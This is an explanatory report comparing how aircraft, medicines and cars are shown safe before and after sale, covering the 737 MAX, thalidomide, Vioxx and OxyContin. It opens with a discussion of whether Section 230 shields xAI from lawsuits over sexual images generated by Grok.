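Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 is the main legal shield for online platforms. It prevents courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplies. If a user uploads a fake nude picture to a social network, the victim can usually sue the user but not the network. The law has never blocked federal criminal prosecutions, including those over CSAM.

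Nobody has settled whether the shield covers a picture made by the company's own model. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so one picture can have two creators. According to The Verge (2026), St. Clair argues that the shield does not cover Grok's output because xAI itself created it. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, expects the Tennessee case to test the same boundary.

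xAI's best reply would be that the user supplied both the photograph and the idea, and that Grok only carried out the instruction. Courts have protected neutral tools that users put to unlawful purposes. In a 2008 case about the housing site Roommates.com, a federal appeals court asked whether the site had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. An open comment box had not, but a form that required users to answer discriminatory questions had.

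That test seems to favor the victims. The user supplies a lawful photograph of a clothed woman, and the model draws the nude body that makes the image unlawful. The user is also responsible for giving the instruction, but a company that is responsible even "in part" counts as a content provider. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text goes beyond selecting or sorting other people's content and so would not be protected. His remark has no legal force, but it suggests that the argument could succeed.

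Even then, the law could treat the same picture differently depending on who posts it. When the @Grok account posts an edited photograph, an xAI product has made it and an xAI account has published it. When a user saves the picture and posts it again, X is hosting content that a user supplied, and Section 230 gives X a much better defense against a lawsuit. A victim might therefore recover damages for the making of the picture but not for most of its spread.

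Courts may also avoid deciding who created the image. Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims* reports that judges in recent social media cases have separated claims about other people's content, which Section 230 bars, from claims about a company's own design choices or failure to warn. If a judge decides that a claim about missing safeguards concerns Grok's design, it won't matter who created the image. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that xAI owed them a duty, that they suffered an injury the law recognizes, and that a better-designed generator would have prevented it.

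## How is an aircraft shown to be safe before it carries passengers?

Aviation regulators decide whether an airliner is safe enough before it carries passengers, and the manufacturer has to supply the evidence. Courts, by contrast, usually judge a product's safety after it has harmed someone. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) examines a new design in a process called type certification. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does the same in Europe under very similar rules.

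### From application to certificate

The manufacturer and the FAA first agree on the certification basis, the list of rules the design has to meet. For a large airliner, most of these rules come from Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations, normally the version in force on the application date. If the design includes a feature the rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The manufacturer then proposes how it will prove compliance with each rule.

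Engineers start the hazard assessment early, while they can still change the design cheaply. They list everything the aircraft has to do and ask what would happen if each function stopped, worked badly or started at the wrong moment. Wheel brakes, for instance, could fail on landing or lock during takeoff. The engineers rate how severe each outcome would be, and that rating determines how rare the failure must be and how much analysis it needs.

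Tests then check the engineers' predictions. On the ground, the structure has to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. Company pilots fly the prototypes first, and FAA pilots join the program once the agency grants a Type Inspection Authorization. According to Aviation A2Z's *boeing 737 max 7 and 10 enter final certification stages* (2026), this authorization confirms that the aircraft is likely to meet the standards.

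If the FAA accepts the evidence, it issues a type certificate, which approves the design. The manufacturer needs a separate approval to build copies, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. The FAA and EASA accept much of each other's work, so an American manufacturer doesn't have to repeat the whole process in Europe. EASA concentrates on new or risky features before it issues its own certificate.

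### The worse the failure, the rarer it must be

The central rule for aircraft systems, 14 CFR 25.1309, limits the probability of a failure according to its severity. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on how to comply, gives the numerical limits. EASA uses the same categories.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
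| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 (no calculation required) |
| Major | Much smaller safety margin, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

Data on how often parts fail are imprecise, so an estimate up to three times above either of the last two limits can still pass.

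The figure of one in a billion goes back to British work on Concorde in the 1960s. The British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and blamed aircraft systems for roughly a tenth of them. It therefore wanted systems to cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard proved impractical, so the authority later assumed that an airliner had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

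limit per failure = 1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion

The FAA adopted this approach in 1982 and still uses the same numbers. The figure of 100 was only an assumption, and a modern airliner may well have more.

Suppose airlines fly 5,000 aircraft of one type for 60,000 hours each, or 300 million hours in all. A kind of catastrophic failure that is exactly as likely as the limit allows would have about a 26% chance of happening at least once in those hours. If 100 kinds of failure were each that likely, there would be about 30 accidents. The FAA doesn't treat its limits as accident-rate goals, and it considers the safety record of aircraft designed this way acceptable, so most catastrophic failures are presumably much rarer than the limit allows.

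The rule also forbids any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. And if experience shows that a catastrophic failure can happen, the FAA won't accept a calculated probability of one in a billion as sufficient.

### Why test flights can't prove one in a billion

A manufacturer would need 3 billion flight hours without a failure to show, by the 3/n rule, that failures occur less than once in a billion hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to log those hours. The Boeing 737 MAX 7 had more than 1,000 hours of flight and ground tests before its approval in August 2026, according to Mexico Business News' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 for Commercial Flight*. Even 1,000 hours in the air without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about one in 330 hours.

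But engineers can measure common failures and calculate how often they would happen together. If a part fails once in 100,000 hours, a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year will have about three failures a year. Test pilots can switch off one hydraulic system and see whether the others still control the aircraft. Engineers then combine the failure rates from fleet records with the results of these tests.

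Software needs different evidence because it doesn't wear out. A programming error is there from the first flight but takes effect only under certain conditions. The FAA accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex, integrated system, so manufacturers instead follow a disciplined process in which they check that the requirements are complete and correct and that the finished system meets them. The worse the possible result of an error, the stricter the process has to be.

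### A fault tree with two channels

Engineers often combine the probabilities in a fault tree. They put the accident they want to prevent at the top and work down through the failures that could cause it. An AND gate joins failures that must all happen together to cause the event above them, and engineers multiply their probabilities if the failures are independent. An OR gate joins failures that can each cause the event alone, and engineers add their probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are small.

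Take a system with two channels, either of which can do the whole job. Each fails once in 100,000 flight hours, and both work at the start of a one-hour flight. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing both during the flight is:

1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion

That is ten times better than the limit for a catastrophic failure. Now suppose that 1% of failures strike both channels at once, perhaps because the channels share a power supply. The tree gains an OR gate with a second route to the accident:

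1% × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 million

The second route is about 1,000 times as likely as the first, and the system now misses the limit by a factor of 100. A third channel with the same weakness wouldn't help.

| Channels | All failures independent | 1% of failures strike every channel |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Two | 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 10 million |
| Three | 1 in 1 quadrillion | About 1 in 10 million |

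A two-channel system meets the limit only if fewer than one failure in 10,000 affects both channels. Fleet records could hardly confirm a share that small, because that would require observing tens of thousands of failures. The manufacturer therefore has to argue from the design, for example by showing that the channels have separate wiring, power and sensors. The FAA also treats multiple failures as one unless the manufacturer shows they are independent, so the system with the shared power supply breaks the ban on single failures as well as the numerical limit.

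Engineers look for common causes of failure in three ways. They examine each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage other equipment nearby. They consider outside events such as lightning, a bird strike or a burst tire. They also look for mistakes that could affect every channel, such as an error in a shared specification. Physical separation doesn't protect against these mistakes, because two computers running the same faulty program will produce the same error.

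Failures that nobody notices weaken a backup too. If one channel can fail silently, the aircraft may fly for weeks with only the other. With the failure rates above, the pair meets the limit only if a check would reveal a silent failure within about 10 flight hours:

10 × 1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 1 billion

### Changes and defects after approval

A type certificate covers one design, so the manufacturer needs approval for later changes. Boeing has added new versions of the 737, including the first MAX in 2017, by amending the original 1967 certificate. Parts that the manufacturer changes significantly generally have to meet current rules, while unaffected parts can continue to meet the old ones.

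The FAA expects at least an assessment of how any change affects the existing safety analysis. The result may be a short statement that the old analysis still applies, or a plan for new analysis and tests. This avoids a lot of unnecessary work, but it depends on somebody recognizing when a small change to one system has large effects elsewhere.

Manufacturers must also report dangerous defects that appear in service, generally within 24 hours of identifying them in the United States and 72 hours in Europe. The FAA can then issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or change an aircraft. In August 2026 it ordered crack inspections on 471 MAX jets, although nobody had found such cracks in them (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *FAA orders crack inspections for hundreds of Boeing 737 Max jets*). The cracks had appeared in older 737s with a similar design. Boeing sent inspection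 instructions for those older jets in 2019, and the FAA made the checks compulsory in 2021. Regulators can therefore act on a defect before it appears in a related model, but the binding order for the MAX came seven years after Boeing's first instructions for the older jets.

### How the 737 MAX passed

The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing wanted the aircraft to handle like its predecessors, so it added MCAS, software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False sensor readings triggered it repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in all.

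Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognize and correct it within about four seconds. A part that fails once in 100,000 hours meets the limit for a major failure, but fails 10,000 times too often for a catastrophic one. The ban on single failures didn't apply, because it covers only those with catastrophic effects. Indonesia's accident investigators found in 2019 that a worse rating would also have required Boeing to do a more rigorous analysis, including a fault tree.

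In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS. In the simulator, Boeing had moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, but had not reproduced the false sensor reading that could activate MCAS. In the accidents, that reading also caused the pilot's control column to shake and produced false warnings about speed and altitude, so the crews had to work out what was wrong amid several alarms. A House of Representatives committee later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a 2012 simulator session and called the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't give the FAA this information.

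The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of a pilot's error. If pilots can recognize the warning and their workload isn't excessive, the safety analysis may assume that they respond correctly. A claim of one accident in a billion hours can therefore depend on a human reaction whose probability hasn't been calculated. If one crew in 100 responded too late to a failure that occurs once in 100,000 hours, there would be one accident every 10 million hours, or 100 times the limit. Under the current guidance, manufacturers should consider what happens if the crew reacts late or not at all.

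Boeing also changed MCAS during development. The first version worked only at high speed, needed both a steep angle and strong g-forces, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. Boeing reviewed the new version internally and kept the old rating. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change. Some of the agency's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not. An international panel of regulators convened by the FAA concluded in October 2019 that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function in the documents Boeing submitted.

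In its final report in September 2020, the House committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. The agency had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents reported possible undue pressure. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training group about MCAS.

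Reports from aircraft in service gave the FAA one more chance to act. After the first crash, the agency ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond, but it estimated internally that the fleet could still have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a permanent fix. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash happened before Boeing finished.

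An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification process was effective, and that treating the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not necessarily have made it safer. The committee may be right on the second point, since a new certificate would not by itself have corrected a mistaken assumption about pilots. The Indonesian investigators also found errors in maintenance and in the crew's response. But maintenance errors and slow reactions are foreseeable, and the safety analysis should have allowed for them.

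Boeing's new software compares both sensors instead of relying on one, and it stays off if they disagree too much. It activates only once per event and leaves the pilots enough control to override it. The FAA also required simulator training before it let the MAX return to service in November 2020. EASA carried out its own review and approved the aircraft's return in January 2021.

### Can a manufacturer check itself?

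The FAA can't match the staff or detailed knowledge of a company that designs airliners, so its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) program lets approved companies do some certification work on its behalf. Boeing's ODA unit is formally independent of the rest of the company, though Boeing pays its members. Europe's regulator, EASA, also relies on manufacturers. It approves a company's design organization, whose engineers verify compliance, and then decides which of their findings to examine itself.

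Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can alter the flight path without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates the approval of a critical design feature, it must review the assumptions about how people will respond. The FAA also approves the individual members of ODA units, and companies face penalties for interfering with their work. The law also led the FAA to ask for clearer documentation of failures and pilots' response times.

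The MAX 7 went through the stricter process. The FAA (2026) said in its August statement on the approval that it had done or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. It also required updated flight-control software, better crew alerts and a redesigned engine anti-ice system. The old anti-ice system could overheat the engine inlet. The review had begun in 2018.

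Boeing has regained a separate authority, to issue airworthiness certificates for finished aircraft. The FAA had withdrawn it for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In May 2025 the agency renewed Boeing's ODA for three years, and from late September Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) reports that the two made comparable findings about production quality and that Boeing regained the authority for all MAX and 787 aircraft on July 20, 2026. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the agency's inspectors will now have more time to look for defects earlier in production.

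The alternating weeks were a sensible test of whether Boeing's inspectors were more lenient than the government's. But the comparison couldn't reveal defects that both groups missed. It also concerned how well Boeing built the aircraft, not how well it had designed them, so a MAX with the original MCAS could have passed a perfect factory inspection.

Production failures can be dangerous too. In January 2024 a panel blew off a MAX 9 in flight because the aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts meant to secure it. That October, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found that the FAA's oversight was not effective. The FAA accepted all 16 of the report's recommendations, according to Flying's *DOT Audit*.

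The FAA is also under pressure to work faster. In October 2026, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called for quicker approvals, citing long delays and foreign competition (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification*). The following month, the inspector general opened another audit, this time of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers. The office last audited the oversight of suppliers in 2008, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

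## How is a medicine tested before it is sold?

Drugmakers test medicines on people because nobody understands the human body well enough to predict everything a new chemical will do in it. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, can often calculate how a whole system will fail from what they know about its parts. Drug tests start with a few people and add more only if the earlier results are acceptable. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether these tests may begin and whether the company may sell the drug.

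### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Researchers first test a drug on cells and animals. They usually give it to two species, including one that isn't a rodent, and look for the highest dose that does no harm. The first dose given to people is normally no more than a tenth of the human equivalent of that dose. If the effective dose is too close to the toxic one, the company usually drops the drug.

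Before the first trial in people, the company sends the FDA its earlier test results and a plan for the trial. The trial can start after 30 days unless the FDA orders a clinical hold, which blocks it until the company has fixed the problem. The FDA can also order a hold later. An ethics committee has to approve the plan, and participants have to give informed consent.

Trials on people generally have three phases. The federal rule *§ 312.21 Phases of an investigation* (eCFR) defines them and gives the typical numbers of participants.

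| Stage | Main question | People | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animals | Is it safe enough to try on people? | None | Harm at or near the useful dose |
| Phase 1 | How does the body handle it, and what doses can people tolerate? | 20 to 80 | Severe side effects |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work against the disease? | Up to several hundred | Too few patients improve |
| Phase 3 | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | Several hundred to several thousand | Harm, little chance of success, or a benefit too clear to withhold |
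| Review | Does the evidence justify selling it for this use? | No new participants | Weak evidence or unacceptable risk |
| After approval | What happens in ordinary use? | Everyone who takes it | New harms that outweigh the benefits |

Researchers write the stopping rules before a trial begins. In a common design for Phase 1 cancer trials, three patients receive a low dose. If none has a severe side effect, the next three receive a higher dose. If one of the three does, three more receive the same dose. The researchers stop raising the dose once two patients at the same level have severe side effects.

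A Phase 2 trial may stop if none of the first 14 patients improves. A drug that helps 20% of patients would fail to help all 14 only 4.4% of the time (0.8¹⁴), so the researchers probably aren't abandoning a useful drug.

In large Phase 3 trials, an independent committee checks the results while the trial is running. Repeated checks raise the risk of a false result. If a company checked a useless drug five times and stopped as soon as a result passed the usual 5% significance test, that risk would be about 14%. The committee therefore demands much stronger evidence at the early checks.

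Companies design their own trials, and the FDA gives them a lot of freedom as long as they protect participants and meet federal standards. But its reviewers can reanalyze the data and inspect the factories and trial sites before they decide whether to approve the medicine. A standard review takes about ten months after the FDA accepts the application.

### How a trial guards against self-deception

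A patient who takes a drug and recovers might have recovered without it. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for companies, explains that a trial has to separate the drug's effect from natural changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation.

A control group shows what happens without the drug. If 60 of 100 patients recover on the drug and 58 of 100 recover on a placebo, the drug may have had little or no effect. When a good treatment already exists, the control group may receive that treatment instead of a placebo.

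Assigning patients at random prevents doctors from choosing who gets the drug. Suppose a useless drug goes mostly to patients with mild disease, 80% of whom recover anyway, compared with 40% of severe cases. If three quarters of the treated patients have mild disease but only one quarter of the untreated patients do, 70% of the treated and 50% of the untreated will recover, so the drug will seem to help one patient in five. Random assignment makes such imbalances a matter of chance, which statisticians can allow for, and it works even for differences that nobody thought to measure. Trials often hide the assignment from patients and doctors too, so that hope doesn't influence how they report symptoms.

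Researchers also have to choose the main outcome in advance. A useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on any one measure. If a company tracks 20 unrelated measures and reports whichever looks best, the chance that the drug appears beneficial rises to about 40% (1 − 0.975²⁰). A developer who builds 20 versions of a filter and reports the best test score makes a similar mistake.

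### Most drugs fail

Only 6.7% of the drugs that enter Phase 1 eventually reach the market, according to Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, which uses data from 2014 to 2023. The figure comes from multiplying the success rates of Phase 1, Phase 2, Phase 3 and the final review:

0.47 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92 = 6.7%

In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* explains that the analysis covers 10,954 development programs and counts a drug separately for each disease. The success rate ranges from 4.5% for respiratory diseases to 19.1% for blood disorders. Some programs end because a competitor reached the market first, so the drugs in the 93% of programs that didn't succeed weren't all dangerous or useless. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual industry benchmark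 at 10% and criticizes how earlier analyses calculated it.

By either figure, a company's belief in its own drug is poor evidence that the drug works. Every drug that fails in Phase 2 had already looked promising enough for someone to pay for human trials.

### Why the company has to prove its case

In 1957 the West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative that it promoted as unusually safe. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies around the world, many of whom had shortened or missing limbs.

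In September 1960, the American company William S. Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. Under a 1938 law, companies had to submit evidence of safety, but they could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed the application, repeatedly found the evidence inadequate and asked for more. She still hadn't approved the drug when Grünenthal withdrew it in November 1961. But Merrell had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 American doctors for what it called research, which the law barely regulated.

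In October 1962, Congress changed the law so that a company could no longer sell a new drug just because the FDA had missed a deadline. The company had to wait for approval and supply "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug worked. The law also gave the FDA more control over tests on people. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so the effectiveness requirement wouldn't by itself have kept it off the market. The requirement still makes sense as a safety rule, because no risk is justified if the drug doesn't work.

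The burden of proof should fall on the company because it has the data, can pay for more and profits from the sale. If the FDA had to prove harm instead, a company would benefit from not looking for it. When Canada's Privacy Commissioner wanted Grok Imagine suspended until its safeguards were proven, xAI could refuse, whereas a drug company can't sell a drug without supplying the evidence.

### What 3,000 patients can't reveal

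If 3,000 people take a drug in trials and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be one in 1,000, by the 3/n rule. At that rate, 2,000 of two million users would have the side effect. Medicines are often tested on fewer than 3,000 people before approval. Among 200 new medicines, the median was 1,708 patients for standard medicines and 438 for those that treat rare diseases.

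Slow harms are even harder to find. For drugs that people take for long periods, the ICH, an international body that coordinates drug regulators and companies, considers 300 to 600 patients usually enough to study side effects over several months. It also asks for 100 patients who have taken the drug for at least a year. If none of those 100 has a particular side effect, that rules out only the possibility that it affects more than about 3% of people in that time. Trials may also leave out pregnant women or people with several illnesses, who may take the drug once it is on sale.

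Testing can miss a harm even when it isn't rare, as happened with the painkiller Vioxx. The FDA approved it in May 1999, after studies of about 5,000 people taking it showed no apparent increase in heart attacks. A trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients, published in 2000, then found heart attacks in 0.4% of those on Vioxx and 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck, which made Vioxx, argued that naproxen had protected the heart, and the trial had no placebo group to test that claim.

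A later trial compared Vioxx with a placebo in 2,586 people to see whether it prevented growths in the bowel. There were 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients a year on Vioxx, compared with 0.78 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate is rough because it applies the risk found in studies to national prescription figures.

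At those rates, a six-month trial with 1,000 people in each group would produce about eight events on Vioxx and four on placebo, and chance often produces a difference that large. Individual doctors could hardly notice the pattern either, because some older patients with arthritis have heart attacks without the drug. A rare and distinctive injury would have been easier to trace to Vioxx.

The FDA was also slow to warn people. Its outside advisers discussed the heart risk in February 2001, but the agency had to negotiate the label's wording with Merck, and the new label didn't appear until April 2002. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order label changes and new safety studies after approval. The agency can also require special controls, such as training for doctors who prescribe a risky drug.

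The same law required the FDA to build a system that searches insurance claims and medical records for signs of harm. Voluntary reports from doctors and patients can reveal an unusual injury, but they don't show how many people took the drug safely. The claims and records include those people, so researchers can see whether a common illness has become more common among users. They still have to allow for other differences between users and non-users, since nobody assigned the drug at random. *Managing risks in drug discovery* links Vioxx to greater caution among regulators and notes that in 2008 the FDA began to require long-term heart-safety trials of new diabetes drugs.

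### Testing for misuse before approval

Drug regulators consider how people might misuse a drug as well as how it affects patients who follow the instructions. If a drug acts on the brain and people might abuse it, the FDA requires the company to study that possibility and include the results in its application. The agency's 2017 guidance explains how to assess a drug's potential for abuse.

Chemists compare the drug with known drugs of abuse and study how easily someone could tamper with it. Other researchers test whether animals will press a lever to get more of it, and whether the animals respond to it as they do to a known drug of abuse. In every human trial, staff record signs such as euphoria and look into missing doses.

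If these results raise concern, the company usually runs a study with a few dozen people who already use similar drugs recreationally but aren't dependent on them. Each participant must first show they can tell a known drug of abuse from a placebo. They then receive the new drug, the known drug and the placebo on different days, in random order and without knowing which is which. They rate how much they like the effect on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral.

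The known drug is included to check that the test works. If participants don't like it much more than the placebo, a low score for the new drug is uninformative. The FDA uses all this evidence to recommend how strictly the Drug Enforcement Administration should control the new drug. A useful medicine with a high score can still be sold, but the result affects who can prescribe it and what warnings it carries.

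Such studies can predict whether people will want to abuse a drug, but not how many will abuse it after years of marketing. They also can't predict what people will do when one drug becomes harder to abuse.

### What happened after OxyContin changed

OxyContin is a strong opioid painkiller that releases its dose slowly. When the FDA approved it in 1995, the label said that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability", but no clinical study had tested that belief. People learned to bypass the slow release and get the whole dose at once. In 2007 the company behind the drug pleaded guilty to misbranding it, admitting that some employees had promoted it as less addictive than other opioids.

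In August 2010, Purdue Pharma replaced its OxyContin tablets with a version that was harder to crush or dissolve. Theodore Cicero and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 people entering treatment for opioid dependence. In the 21 months after the change, the share who named OxyContin as their main drug fell from 35.6% to 12.8%. Over the same period, the share who had recently used heroin nearly doubled. Among a smaller group who had abused both versions, 24% had found a way around the new tablet's protection, and 66% said they had switched to another opioid, most often heroin.

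Economists compared states to measure the effect on overdose deaths nationwide, which a survey of people in treatment can't show. Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Liccardo Pacula found in 2018 that heroin deaths rose more after 2010 in states where OxyContin abuse had been more common. They attributed up to 80% of the national increase in heroin deaths to the new tablet. William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power concluded in 2019 that the tablet had not reduced the combined number of deaths from heroin and prescription opioids, because a heroin death replaced each death it prevented.

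The exact share is uncertain because heroin was becoming easier to get and police were closing clinics that sold prescriptions freely. These changes could explain the whole result only if they followed the earlier pattern of OxyContin abuse across states, which seems unlikely. In 2020, most of the FDA's outside advisers agreed that the new tablet had reduced snorting and injection of OxyContin, but not that it had reduced overdoses.

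The reformulation therefore succeeded on the measure most closely tied to the product but probably failed on the most important one. It may still have protected people who had not yet become dependent, but that benefit is hard to detect in deaths over the first few years. People whom ChatGPT refuses can similarly turn to unfiltered apps on Hugging Face.

### The cost of waiting

If a drug would save 5,000 lives a year, 5,000 people die for each year it is delayed. Critics of the FDA argue that its officials have too little reason to care about those deaths. An official who approves a drug as harmful as thalidomide will have to answer to Congress, but the families of people who died waiting usually don't know that a drug could have helped. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching Americans, and that the loss outweighed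 the benefit of keeping ineffective drugs off the market.

Defenders reply that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that many of the missing ones may not have worked. When the FDA applied the new standard to older medicines, it found about 1,050 of more than 3,400 products ineffective. Also, no one knows in advance which drug will save the 5,000 lives. Nearly half of the drugs that reach Phase 3 fail there, so selling them all at that point would expose many patients to risks without benefit.

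Since 1992, the FDA has been able to approve drugs for serious diseases on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumor, while the company runs further trials. This can save years, but mistakes are slow to correct. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, and the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

Regulators cause only part of the delay. The average gap between one trial and the next grew by three months in 2025, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). The FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) estimates that companies could save 6 to 12 months at the start of development by preparing only the manufacturing data that a first human trial requires. In September, the agency launched a pilot program that pairs drugmakers with research institutions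 to reach human testing sooner (Wu, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*, 2026).

The sharpest current dispute is about how many large trials a company should have to run. The FDA traditionally expected two, though the law has allowed one with supporting evidence since 1997. In February, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one would normally be enough. Makary was then FDA commissioner, and Prasad ran the agency's center for vaccines and other biological products. They estimate that a single trial costs $30 million to $150 million. They accept that a second trial cuts the chance of approving an inert substance from 250 in 10,000 to about 6 in 10,000, but argue that modern biology gives other reasons for confidence.

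How much that matters depends on how many of the drugs in these trials work. The table is for hypothetical trials that each detect 90% of working drugs and wrongly pass 2.5% of useless ones.

| Drugs that really work | Useless drugs among those that pass one trial | Among those that pass two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2.7% | 0.08% |
| 1 in 10 | 20% | 0.7% |

If biology is as good a guide as Prasad and Makary believe, the first row applies and one trial works fairly well. For a poorly understood disease, the second row may be more accurate, and the FDA's draft guide says that a single trial may have to meet a stricter standard. Requiring two successful trials would also reject more working drugs, 19% instead of 10%. Two trials with the same design can share the same flaw, just as two filters can, so the guide says that trials with different designs may be more persuasive.

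The FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs may be smaller than it sounds. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017, approvals were already most often based on one study. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, called the officials' other criteria reasonable but wanted more detail. Richard Pazdur, who had briefly led the FDA's drug center, said the policy was one reason he left the agency. The European Medicines Agency's leaders argued in September against making one trial a "rigid, default position", according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*.

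A single trial can also leave less evidence about side effects. The FDA warns that a trial large enough to prove a benefit may be too small or too short to show that the drug is safe. A company that sees no case of a particular harm among 3,000 people can rule out rates above one in 1,000, but with 1,500 people it can rule out only rates above one in 500.

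## How is a car approved, and what happens when a defect appears later?

Carmakers in the United States can start selling a new model without government safety approval. Aircraft and medicines need official approval first, and so do cars in the European Union. Both the American and European car systems rely on recalls to correct defects that appear only on the road.

### Self-certification in the United States

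The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal safety standards for cars but doesn't approve any car. According to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026), manufacturers certify their own vehicles and must use "reasonable care" in doing so. They don't have to crash a car to certify it. SEMA, a trade association for car-parts makers, tells its members they can also use engineering analysis or computer simulation. NHTSA (2020) confirmed that the test procedures in its standards apply to the agency's own checks.

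For those checks, NHTSA buys new cars and tests a small random sample. If a car breaks a standard or has a safety defect, the manufacturer must tell the agency within five working days of establishing the problem. It must also tell the owners and normally has to fix the car for free. A car can meet every standard and still be defective, because the standards don't cover everything that can go wrong. When NHTSA suspects a defect, it opens a preliminary evaluation, which it can upgrade to an engineering analysis. The agency can eventually order a recall, though most companies act before that.

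The Congressional Research Service (2021) credits federal standards with contributing to an 80% fall in the fatality rate over six decades. Large safety gains are therefore possible under self-certification, though the figure doesn't show whether approval before sale would have saved more people. The system's weakness is that the company usually learns of a defect first. General Motors began recalling cars with faulty ignition switches in February 2014, about ten years after some of its engineers came across the problem. The company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

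### Approval before sale in Europe

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) requires a national authority to approve each new type of car before anyone can sell it. An approved laboratory, called a technical service, tests sample vehicles or supervises the manufacturer's tests. One country's approval is valid throughout the EU. The manufacturer then certifies that each car it builds matches the approved type.

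Officials see the evidence before the car reaches the public, but they examine only a few samples, which the manufacturer supplies. The manufacturer can also choose which country to apply in and pays the laboratory, so an authority or laboratory known to be strict may lose business.

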